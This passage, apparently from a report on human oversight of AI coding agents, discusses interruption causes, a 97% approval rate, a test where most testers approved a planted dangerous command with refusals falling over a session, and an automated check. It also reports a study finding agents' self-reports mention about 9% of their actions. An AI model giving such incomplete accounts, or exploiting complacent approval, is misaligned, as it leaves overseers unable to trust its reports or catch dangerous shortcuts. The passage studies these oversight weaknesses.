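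Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. People who distrust the tool may also give up before their 750th session. Many interruptions also have causes other than distrust. Anthropic's own model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the user already had enough help.

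Approval records have the same gap as the grocery robot's interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requested actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% could mean that users approve carelessly or that the requests are safe. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, makes the general point that a record of acceptances and rejections alone cannot distinguish real review from rubber-stamping.

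Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which resembles the complacency in the engine-monitoring experiments. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check as the default on several of its plans. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment measured how often people approve dangerous commands, but not how often they refuse safe ones.

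Users who want to judge an agent better may lack the information to do so. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports on their own work mentioned only about 9% of the actions they had taken, and focused on outcomes. A user who reads that a task succeeded can't tell from such a report whether the agent took a dangerous shortcut. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for studies that follow users over time to see whether their trust comes to match agents' actual reliability. Those studies would need to record how reliable the agent was in each kind of task, as well as how often people approved or interrupted its work.
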